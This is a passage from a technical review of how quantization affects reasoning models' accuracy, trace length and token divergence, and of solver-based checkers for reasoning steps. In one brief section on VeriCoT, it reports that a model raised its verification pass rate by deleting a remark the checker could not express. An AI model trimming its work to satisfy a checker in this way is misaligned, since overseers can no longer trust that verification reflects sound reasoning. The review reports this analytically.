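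| Method errors only, continued the same way | 32.5 |
| Random problems with full solutions | 32.3 |
| All failures with full solutions | 23.7 |

Training on random problems produced about two fifths of the gain, so part of the repair comes from extra training in mathematics. Training on the same failures with complete solutions made the models worse than before, so the location of the error matters too. Training on conceptual errors helped more than training on any other single type, which is odd if quantization mainly damages calculation, but the differences between the types are small.

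### Right answers that the model abandons

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so they have room to reach an answer and then move away from it. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested QwQ-32B and four R1 students with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They had GPT-5 sort the smallest student's failures on MATH-500 into four types: logical errors, arithmetic errors, a category for formatting and other problems, and overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer but does not give it as its final answer. On a subset of these failures, GPT-5 agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.

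| Version of the 1.5B student | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Failures | Overthinking | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 5,156 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,813 | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit FlatQuant (weights, activations and cache) | 66.4% | 8,041 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 47.0% | 23,444 | 265 | 139 | 52% |

One problem was to find the largest eight-digit integer in base 2 and write it in base 10. The original model answered 255 in about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also added 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and got 255. It then wrote "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?", tried other interpretations and never stopped.

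With 3-bit AWQ, the model failed on 193 more problems than the original, and overthinking accounts for 120 of them. With 3-bit GPTQ, overthinking errors doubled, but total errors did too, so the share due to overthinking hardly changed. Overthinking is therefore not always the main cause of this model's loss of accuracy.

GPT-5 probably also chose overthinking more often because its instructions required that category whenever the model found the right answer at any point, even if a later miscalculation produced the wrong one. A 23,000-token trace also has more chances than a 5,000-token one to reach the right number along the way, sometimes by luck.

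### The words at which the models diverge

To find out where quantization changes the text, Lotfi and colleagues gave the original model and its 3-bit AWQ version the same text and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. They grouped these measurements by the token the quantized model sampled at each position, then calculated an average for each token that occurred at least 50 times.

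The average divergence was highest for words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", along with some ordinary connecting words. It was lowest for digits, brackets and other mathematical symbols. Divergence also correlated strongly (rank correlation 0.92) with the original model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens.

This makes sense if quantization adds a little noise everywhere. After "4 × 6 =", nearly all the probability is on "24", so a little noise rarely changes which token the model samples. At the end of a finished calculation, "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" may all be plausible, and the same noise can change which of them comes next. If "Wait" comes next, the model starts another round of checking.

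A word that tends to occur at uncertain positions would have a high average divergence in any case, so the averages do not show that quantization favors "Wait" in particular. The traces give more direct evidence that quantization favors high-divergence words, which were about 0.6 times as frequent as the low-divergence symbols in the original model's traces and 1.15 times as frequent in the quantized model's. The arithmetic can also go wrong despite the low averages for digits. A long trace contains thousands of digits, most of them easy to predict, so one wrong digit can spoil the answer without noticeably affecting the average.

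### Making the model hesitate less

If words like "wait" cause the failures, making them rarer should help. Before the program draws a token, the network gives each candidate a raw score, from which the program calculates its probability. Lotfi and colleagues chose 50 words that express doubt or a change of direction and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their scores at every position:

z′(v) = z(v) − λ

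This penalty lowers the odds of drawing each of these words relative to all the others and requires no training. The tests covered eight values of λ from 0.5 to 4. On average across six quantized versions of the 1.5B student and five benchmarks, the penalty shortened traces by 12 to 23% without lowering accuracy.

The effect depends on which words are penalized. Penalizing 50 random tokens changed almost nothing, while penalizing the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence lengthened traces by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Raising the scores of the doubting words made traces up to 445% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

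The penalty raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the 1.5B student, quantized with 3-bit AWQ, from 47.0% to 61.2%. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, but other errors rose from 126 to 136. The penalty recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost to quantization, so most of the loss has other causes or needs another remedy.

The accuracy gains for larger models are less convincing, and shorter traces are the more reliable benefit. Lotfi and colleagues report the best of the eight penalties for each version, which they chose using the test scores. Average accuracy typically varied by one to two points between penalties, so picking the best would produce an apparent gain of about that size by chance. Most reported gains are about three points or less. The penalty also helped the original models, and it raised the 14B student's average by 3.4 points at full precision but by only 0.6 with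 3-bit AWQ.

### Longer traces at similar accuracy

Quantization is supposed to save computation, and longer traces can cancel the saving even when the answers stay right. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026), the researchers define a token inflation ratio for a set of questions:

inflation = (mean tokens of the quantized model − mean tokens of the original) / mean tokens of the original × 100%

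After 3-bit GPTQ quantization, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning trace on MBPP, a set of programming problems, grew from 4,692 to 9,704 tokens, an increase of 107%. These counts exclude the final answer. The table gives averages over MBPP and five other reasoning benchmarks for this model and the larger Qwen3-30B, both in versions trained to write long traces.

| Quantization | 4B accuracy (points) | 4B tokens | 30B accuracy (points) | 30B tokens |
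|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, plain rounding | −11.3 | +42.5% | +0.8 | +43.0% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | −0.9 | +12.0% | −0.2 | +3.7% |
| 4-bit AWQ | +0.7 | +8.2% | −0.7 | +14.4% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | −5.4 | +48.7% | −0.1 | +19.0% |
| 3-bit AWQ | −26.8 | +276.1% | −6.4 | +32.8% |

The 30B model with plain 4-bit rounding answered as accurately as the original but wrote 43% more. Even a moderate increase in length can cancel the speedup from quantization. On one set of reasoning tasks, the 4-bit version of the 4B model generated each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original, but it took 292 seconds in total and the original took 285.

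Lian and colleagues used only 100 questions from each benchmark and 30 from AIME. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable token. Chance can move a score on 100 questions by several points, so a real loss of accuracy might go unnoticed. The mean length is also sensitive to a few traces that never end. The Qwen models can handle about 256,000 tokens, and one trace that long would raise the mean over 100 questions by about 2,500 tokens.

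Endless traces are probably only part of the explanation. With 3-bit GPTQ, both models wrote more steps on most MBPP problems, and many traces contained more steps that closely resembled another step in the same trace.

In the 30B model, traces lengthened more on questions the original model had answered correctly, and some traces on the other questions became shorter. Lian and colleagues infer that a quantized model needs extra computation to reach the same answer. Selection may explain part of this pattern. The original model's traces for correctly answered questions presumably contained no long detours, so almost any disturbance would tend to lengthen them, while traces that already contained detours could easily become shorter.

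With 3-bit GPTQ, three different instructions to be brief shortened the 4B model's traces on MBPP, but accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points. Some of the extra text therefore seems to be useful, or at least hard to remove without removing something useful. Improving the quantization was more effective. When Lian and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on the model's own mathematical traces instead of encyclopedia text, average accuracy rose from 28% to 65% and the average trace shrank from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens. Training the model with the rounding in place improved both figures further, to 68% and 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 for the original model. Length and accuracy improved together, which suggests that long traces result largely from the damage rounding does to the network.

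### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues attribute the damage from quantization to faulty methods and calculation, while Lotfi and colleagues emphasize the models' failure to stop. The two groups examined very different reasoning traces and classified them by different rules.

| | Failures examined | Precision | Rule for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Short numbered solutions by seven chat models | 4-bit weights, or 8-bit weights and activations | The first wrong step decides |
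| Lotfi and colleagues | Long traces by one reasoning model | 3-bit weights, or 4-bit weights, activations and cache | Overthinking, if the model finds the right answer anywhere |

The two studies can label the same trace differently. Suppose a model correctly answers the baker's problem with 15 rolls, starts again to check, writes "4 × 6 = 26" and ends with 17. Li and colleagues would label this an execution error because of the miscalculation, while Lotfi and colleagues would label it overthinking because the model abandoned a correct answer. Both labels are accurate, and the two studies' percentages don't contradict each other.

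Liu and colleagues quantized the 32B R1 student's weights, activations and cache to a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and one trace they printed shows both hesitation and a copying error. The task was to find an angle between two vectors. The model calculated the first vector correctly, then wrote repeated doubts about it without changing it. For the second vector, it copied a coordinate as −1 instead of −2. Its later check missed the error because it used the same wrong coordinate, and the model wrote "Correct" and answered 126 degrees instead of 120.

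A failure to stop also doesn't explain every large drop in accuracy. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, 3-bit AWQ cut the 8B Llama student's AIME score from 44.4% to 12.2%, but the model's traces grew by only 2%. They did not classify this model's errors, so what went wrong in those traces is unknown. The evidence that overthinking can become the main type of failure comes from one small model under one severe form of quantization.

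The studies agree more closely about the length of reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues found that traces stayed about as long as the original model's when accuracy held, and grew mainly in small models with 3-bit weights or with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits. Lotfi and colleagues measured length changes between −4% and +16% with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit results of Lian and colleagues, except those for plain rounding, fall in a similar range. Increases this small could easily be missed or arise by chance. The main conflicting result is for the 30B model, whose traces grew by 19% under 3-bit GPTQ with almost no measured loss of accuracy. A larger test is needed to tell whether its accuracy really held.

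### A valid derivation with a wrong ending

Traces are harder to check when a model abandons an answer. In the base 2 example, the model wrote a complete and valid derivation of 255 before considering other readings of the question. A grader that checks only the final answer would record a failure and miss the derivation. A checker that looks only for false steps might find no errors, because arithmetic cannot refute a question such as "maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" A checker that accepts answers based on their traces must therefore confirm both that the steps are valid and that they lead to the model's final answer.

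## How small differences per token add up over a long trace

Compression slightly changes the probability of almost every token, and a long trace contains thousands of tokens. How much this harms the answers depends on how errors accumulate. The simplest model of error accumulation predicts that long traces almost always fail.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose a solution takes n steps and the model gets each step right independently with probability p. The probability that the whole solution is right is then pⁿ. If compression lowered a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 98%, its chance of getting a 50-step solution right would fall from about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) to about 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

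Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions to calculate the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 34 steps at p = 0.98, so doubling the error rate roughly halves the number of steps a model can complete at that success rate.

The 1.5B R1 student solved 86% of MATH-500 problems with traces of about 5,000 tokens, far more than the formula gives when applied to tokens with a 1% error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts an argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that this error rate leaves only 37% of 100-token outputs correct. At 5,000 tokens, practically none would be, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong.

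### Why real traces depart from the model

One reason is that most tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes separate error rates for k key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token trace has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the trace succeeds 82% of the time. Models also correct themselves. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs four errors out of five, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a 50-step trace succeeds 90% of the time instead of 61%. Many different traces also lead to the same answer, so a model that departs from one correct trace may still follow another.

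Earlier errors also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. To find out why, the researchers replaced earlier totals in the input with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the input contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

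Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. But their earlier traces were no longer in the input, and they did not refer back to their earlier totals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning models are immune to errors within a single trace.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this dependence with a simple recurrence, which it does not fit to data. If the error rate is q̄ after correct steps, and earlier errors raise it in proportion to a constant c, the error rate at step t is approximately

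qₜ = q̄ · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q̄ = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate averaged across traces reaches 11% by step 50. But within each trace, the rate stays at 1% until the first error, so 61% of traces would still have no errors. The average error rate over all 50 steps is 4.2%, and putting that into pⁿ would give only 12%. This estimate is too low because errors cluster in the same traces, which leaves more traces without any.

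### KL divergence, total variation and flips

These models count errors, but studies of compression often measure how far the compressed model has moved from the original. Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token v after the same text. Three common measures are:

- **KL divergence** here means the forward KL from distillation, with the original model in place of the teacher. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.
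- **Total variation** = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, interpret it as the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **A token flip** occurs when the two models have different most probable tokens.

The table applies all three to two invented positions in a trace.

| Position | Original | Compressed | Total variation | KL | Flip |
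|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a finished calculation | "So" 0.40, "Wait" 0.35, "Therefore" 0.25 | "So" 0.36, "Wait" 0.40, "Therefore" 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.006 | Yes |
| After "4 × 6 =" | "24" 0.97, "26" 0.02, "28" 0.01 | "24" 0.92, "26" 0.06, "28" 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.022 | No |

Total variation is the same in both rows, but KL is four times as large after "4 × 6 =". The top token flips only at the position where the model might be uncertain. After "4 × 6 =", the compressed model would still write "24" with greedy decoding, but with sampling it would write a wrong number 8% of the time instead of 3%.

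### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

Researchers also call it a flip when an answer changes between right and wrong. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted these flips in chat models. A Cohere model scored 69.5% on GSM8K both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers flipped, about half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

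Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as an exact identity. If V of N answers flip, and a share f of those flips are improvements, then

new score = old score + V · (2f − 1) / N

When half of the flips are improvements, the score does not change, however large V is.

The gains balance the losses even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change.

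By their figures, the original model answered 632 of every 1,000 questions correctly, and 4-bit quantization made about 32 of those answers wrong. Quantization also changed about 49 of the 368 wrong answers, half of them to the right option. The net loss was only 8 correct answers, although 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Some answer flips may be weak evidence about the effects of compression, because a model that is almost evenly split between two answers can switch after any tiny disturbance. On MMLU, the mildest quantization flipped at most 1.4% of answers, so trivial disturbances probably account for few of the flips there. Dutta and colleagues report no results for equally mild quantization on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution and one early token can alter everything after it.

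### How many token choices change

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured token flips in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The copies were made by several kinds of quantization and pruning, by removing whole layers, and by adding random noise to the weights. Each copy read the same text as its original, usually text the original had written, so an early difference could not change what either model read later.

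The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.10 therefore means the two models rank different tokens first at about one position in ten.

This ratio is near one apparently because compression disturbs token scores much as random noise would. When Felicio simulated such noise on the original models' outputs, the simulation reproduced the ratios with a median error of about 3%. Mathematics alone does not guarantee the ratio. Felicio proves only that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the probabilities of the original's two most likely tokens. In the table of invented positions, that minimum is 0.025 after the finished calculation and 0.475 after "4 × 6 =". The theorem would allow several times more flips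 than compression causes. The ratio is also not always so close to one. In a later test on three new models, it fell to 0.91 for one of them on code.

### The square root of KL

Published reports give KL more often than total variation, but KL is harder to convert into a number of flips. Suppose compression shifts token scores by a small amount ε. The gap between the two leading tokens then changes in proportion to ε, and so does the number of flips. KL is at its minimum, zero, when the models agree, so for small shifts it grows in proportion to ε². The number of flips therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL.

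A large reduction in KL therefore brings a smaller reduction in flips. Gemma-3 models trained with 4-bit rounding in place had 29 to 57% of the KL that ordinary 4-bit rounding produced, but 55 to 77% of the flips.

The relation fails when compression is severe. Above a KL of about 0.25 nats, flips increase faster than the square root of KL. Plain rounding gave a median KL of 0.0009 nats at 8 bits and 0.108 at 4 bits, but some 4-bit models reached 0.75. At 2 bits, KL was 8 to 18 nats and almost every token flipped.

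It also fails when comparing results measured on different texts, because the reported KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, and another has a KL of 1 at one position and 0 at the other 99. Both average 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first text and 0.01 for the second. GSM8K solutions resemble the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. The same average KL therefore means fewer flips on GSM8K than on ordinary prose.

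The number of flips per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of copies measured on different models and texts, and found that the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

### From tokens to whole traces

Total variation also gives a guarantee about answers. For a given question, let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the original and the compressed model write the whole trace y, including the answer. A model's accuracy on the question is the total probability of R, the set of traces that end in the right answer. The two accuracies satisfy

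|P(R) − Q(R)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This holds because total variation is the total probability that shifts from some traces to others, so the probability of any set of traces can't change by more than that. Qamar and colleagues prove the related result that grouping outputs into answers never increases total variation.

The next task is to bound TV(P, Q) by the differences at single tokens. Let c be the text before token t, and v the token itself. The difference between the two models' probabilities for c followed by v splits into two parts:

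P(c)·p(v|c) − Q(c)·q(v|c) = P(c)·[p(v|c) − q(v|c)] + [P(c) − Q(c)]·q(v|c)

Taking absolute values, adding up over all c and v, and halving the result gives

TV after t tokens ≤ TV after t − 1 tokens + average over c from P of TV(p(·|c), q(·|c))

Both models start from the same question, so the total variation before the first token is zero. Applying the inequality once per token gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ average over c from P of TV(p(·|c), q(·|c))

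One can pad shorter traces with blank tokens on which the models agree. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to compare two versions of a model during training. Together, the two inequalities mean that accuracy can change by at most the number of tokens times the average total variation per token. The same limit holds for a benchmark, averaged over its questions.

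KL divergence also limits how much accuracy can change. The KL between whole traces equals the sum of the expected KLs at each token, and by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For n tokens with an average KL of k, accuracy can therefore change by at most √(nk/2), which grows with the square root of length rather than linearly.

### What the bound is worth

Felicio's median KLs for plain rounding correspond to a total variation of very roughly 0.01 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. The table gives the largest change in accuracy, in percentage points, that each bound allows at these values. A dash means the bound is 100 points or more, which any change in accuracy would satisfy.

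| Tokens | 8 bits, from TV | 8 bits, from KL | 4 bits, from TV | 4 bits, from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | – | 73 |
| 100 | – | 21 | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | 67 | – | – |
| 5,000 | – | – | – | – |

Over a trace of 5,000 tokens, total variation gives no guarantee about accuracy even for 8-bit rounding, although Liu and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy at 8 bits. To guarantee a loss of at most one percentage point, the average total variation per token would have to be 0.000002, about 5,000 times smaller than it is at 8 bits.

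A sharper calculation doesn't help. If the total variation between the two models' next-token distributions is at most ε after every possible text, one can sample from both models jointly so that all n tokens match with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Accuracy can therefore change by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the compounding-error formula with "the same token" in place of "a correct step". With ε = 0.01 and 5,000 tokens, the limit is almost 100 percentage points.

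Li, Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they bounded the error of a training objective. The classical bound was 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, although the largest possible reward was 1. Their improved bounds were between 4 and 8, depending on what else they assumed about the divergence.

Such bounds are weak because they must cover the worst case, in which every changed token turns a right answer into a wrong one. A stronger guarantee would need information about which tokens affect the answer, which an average divergence does not provide.

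### Closeness and correctness

A compressed model can differ from the original in every trace and still be just as accurate. For example, if it always writes "Therefore" where the original always writes "So", the total variation between their whole traces is 1, the maximum. Conversely, a model that reproduces a 5,000-token trace exactly, except for one digit in the final answer, is always wrong, even though its total variation averages only 0.0002 per token, about a fiftieth of the 8-bit figure.

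Real compression lies between these extremes. With a flip rate of 1%, a 5,000-token trace has about 50 positions where the compressed model's top token differs from the original's, so under greedy decoding their outputs would soon diverge. Accuracy can still hold because many of these flips occur where several words would work, the model can correct some of the harmful ones, and newly correct answers offset newly incorrect ones.

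In tests by Qamar and colleagues, two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1% and 77.2% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but their total variations from the original model were 0.05 and 0.22. The tests measured total variation for a single token at the end of each question, so they do not measure how far longer answers would diverge.

The same amount of divergence can also have opposite effects on accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also accounts for the size of each weight's inputs, raised it by 4.8 points. Although this is only one pair of models, it rules out a fixed conversion from flips to accuracy.

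Nikolić and colleagues compared KL divergence from the original model with average benchmark score in 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to have lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. In these versions, KL still correlated with how many answers flipped, but it did little to predict whether the flips were improvements.

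The researchers chose the cutoff for "closest" partly because the correlation disappeared below it, which makes the result look stronger than it is. But when they selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were similar, −0.07 and −0.23. Each group had only about 20 versions with very similar scores, so they could have missed a modest correlation. KL therefore seems useful for detecting a badly damaged model, but not for choosing among good ones.

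Matching the original model closely also cannot make a copy more reliable than the original. The 7B R1 student fails about 45% of its single attempts at AIME problems, and a compressed copy with a KL of zero would fail just as often. Even if a formal proof showed that the two networks always give the same output, the copy would repeat the original's mistakes along with its correct reasoning.

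## Checking steps with arithmetic and logic solvers

The judges in the medical audit often disagreed about which steps were wrong. A solver applies fixed rules, so anyone can reproduce the verdicts it reaches. But it takes formulas, not sentences, as input, so a program splits the trace into steps, a language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver tests whether that formula follows from the formulas for the problem and the earlier steps.

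### The entailment test

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false assignments with separate procedures for arithmetic and other theories. Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, returns "sat" if it finds values that satisfy all the constraints, "unsat" if it proves that there are none, and "unknown" if it can't decide.

To test a step, the program asks whether the step could be false while everything before it is true. Let Γ stand for the formulas for the premises and the accepted earlier steps, and φ for the formula for the new step. The step follows if

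Γ has a solution, and Γ ∧ ¬φ has none.

The second condition is a proof by contradiction. The first is needed because contradictory premises have no solution whatever is added to them, so any step drawn from them would otherwise pass.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, also test the premises together with the step itself, which separates steps that are false from steps that merely lack support:

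| Γ ∧ φ | Γ ∧ ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Has a solution | No solution | The step follows |
| No solution | Has a solution | The step contradicts the premises |
| Has a solution | Has a solution | The step is unsupported |
| No solution | No solution | The premises contradict each other |

If the language model can't produce a usable formula, the step is untranslatable. If Z3 returns "unknown", the step stays undecided.

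### Three boxes of pens

A shop has three boxes of 12 pens and sells 7 pens from each box. How many are left? A correct translation of the problem is

boxes = 3, pens = 12, sold = 7

total = boxes × pens

left = total − boxes × sold

Suppose a trace begins "3 × 12 = 38, so there are 38 pens." The formula for this step is total = 38. Z3 finds no solution in which the premises and this formula are both true, so the step contradicts the premises. If the program instead adds the formula's negation, total ≠ 38, to the premises, Z3 finds a solution with total = 36, which the program can send back to the model as a correction.

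Another trace begins correctly with 36 and continues "36 − 7 = 29, so 29 pens are left." The subtraction is right, but the shop sold 21 pens. With the premises above, left must be 15, so Z3 rejects left = 29. But suppose the translator overlooked "from each box" and wrote the last premise as

left = total − sold

Now left = 29 follows, so the step passes. Z3's result is correct for the problem it was given, but the correct step for the original problem, "15 pens are left", would fail.

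Other translation errors have different effects. If the translator leaves out the last premise, neither 29 nor 15 is supported. If it includes both versions of that premise, they contradict each other, and a program that did not check that the premises were consistent would accept any number of pens. The translator might also reduce the step to the calculation 36 − 7 = 29, which is true whatever the problem was.

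### Supplying missing premises

Many steps rely on premises the problem doesn't state. "Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023" depends on a rule about ages that most writers would leave out. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for finished traces, VeriCoT, that uses a language model to supply such premises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into first-order logic, which can express facts about individuals and rules about every member of a group. If Z3 finds a step unsupported, Claude generates candidate premises from the question, an accompanying document or common sense. The program drops any that contradict what it has already established and repeats the test with the rest. A trace passes only if every step follows.

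Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets: ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and SARA (questions about US tax law). The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Questions | Traces that pass | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, passing traces | Right answers, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 60.8% |
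| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80.5% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 78.8% |

A pass is strong evidence that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but it adds little evidence on BioASQ, where only about 86 traces passed and the 4-point difference could easily be chance. These figures concern answers, so they don't show how often the checker judged the steps correctly.

Nearly all the passes depend on premises from the language model. When the researchers turned off the search for premises, pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A language model judged that the text supported 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to it, depending on the dataset, and that 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises were acceptable.

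The program can also send its verdicts back to the model, which then revises the trace. This raised pass rates by 8 to 15 points but changed answer accuracy by about 2 points or less, and sometimes lowered it. One tax trace failed because it mentioned that there might be jurisdictional implications, and the solver's language couldn't express "might". The trace passed once the model deleted the remark. A higher pass rate can therefore mean that the model left out what the checker can't handle.

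### Checking while the model writes

By the time VeriCoT examines a trace, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to write every step in three parts: the facts it uses, any unstated assumptions, and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the facts and assumptions entail the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the facts come from the problem and the assumptions are reasonable, with instructions to be lenient. The program combines the two results into a score:

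score = λ · F + (1 − λ) · V

F is 1 if the facts and assumptions are acceptable and consistent, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation fails, and between 0 and 1 if Z3 can prove neither the conclusion nor its negation. If the score is below 0.8, the program discards the step and prompts the model to try again, with a short explanation of what went wrong. After two failed attempts, it accepts the candidate with the highest score. A finished trace can therefore contain steps that scored below 0.8, and later steps may build on them.

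The table gives averages over eight reasoning benchmarks, without and with LogicTrack.

| Model | Right answers | Right answer and every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
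| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% |

Verified traces became much more common, but accuracy usually rose by only a few points. The same kind of check both guides the model and scores the result, which probably inflates the figures in the second column. Each retry can produce a sound step, but it also gives a faulty translation another chance to let a bad step through.

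The solver may not be necessary for the gains in accuracy. On SARA, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gained 10.7 points when the score used only the language model's judgement of the premises, and 12.9 when it used only the solver. Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly more with the judgement alone (11.0 points) than with the solver alone (9.6 points).

### Running the arithmetic and judging the rest

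A program can check a plain calculation by running it, without a solver. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, translates traces into a small formal language. Each step is a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, and lists the earlier facts it depends on. The checker runs the computations and checks that no step relies on a later one. It also tests constraints such as "the robot never enters this cell" if the translator has written them as executable expressions. A language model judges everything else, including all the deductions, so a deduction that passes has no formal guarantee of being correct.

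VeryTrace has a safeguard against the kind of mistake that let "36 − 7 = 29" pass. A translator that has already read the trace may interpret the problem in a way that makes the trace look right, so one language model first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem alone. A second translation step then adds the trace. Compared with translating everything at once, this raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved from 26 to 27 out of 30 and success on small robot-planning tasks from 88% to 95%. On CLUTRR, which asks how people in a story are related, accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. Only the planning result suggests a clear benefit.

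The checker can do more mechanically in some subjects than in others. Programs handled 81% of the checks on computation steps for AIME, between 62% and 71% for robot planning, and 3% for family relationships.

The main experiment allowed up to five rounds of checking and repair. With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking in every role, success on robot planning rose from 60.3% to 89.3%, and the number of AIME problems solved rose from 25 to 27. A simpler method, in which the model writes questions to check its own work, reached 70.0% on planning and solved 26 AIME problems. With VeryTrace, Llama-3.3-70B solved 8 AIME problems instead of 1. But Qwen, which is much stronger at math, wrote the translations and judged the steps, so some of that gain may have come from using Qwen rather than from the formal checks.

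To isolate the effect of the mechanical checks, Zhong and colleagues replaced them with judgements by the language model. The number of AIME problems solved fell from 27 to 25, and success on the largest planning tasks fell from 82% to 77%. They also tested the checker's accuracy more directly by running it on GSM8K solutions with labeled errors. The checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

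### Reasoning in the solver's language

A model can also write formulas as part of its reasoning instead of having another model translate its sentences. Ganguly and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights to do this. The trained models, called Sequent-Prover, write programs in SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, run them in the Z3 solver, read the results and revise the programs before answering.

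The training is a form of distillation because a teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, produced most of the 14,307 sample traces. The researchers used 10,785 of the traces as good examples because each had the right answer and a working program that passed simple tests for relevance to the problem. They then trained the models to prefer good traces to failed or weakly supported ones.

The table compares the models before and after both stages of training, on 7,254 questions from 37 benchmarks. Each model tried every question four times.

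| Model | Right answers per attempt | All four attempts right | Solver calls with errors | Calls returning "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% | 41.3% → 19.0% | 12.3% → 35.3% |
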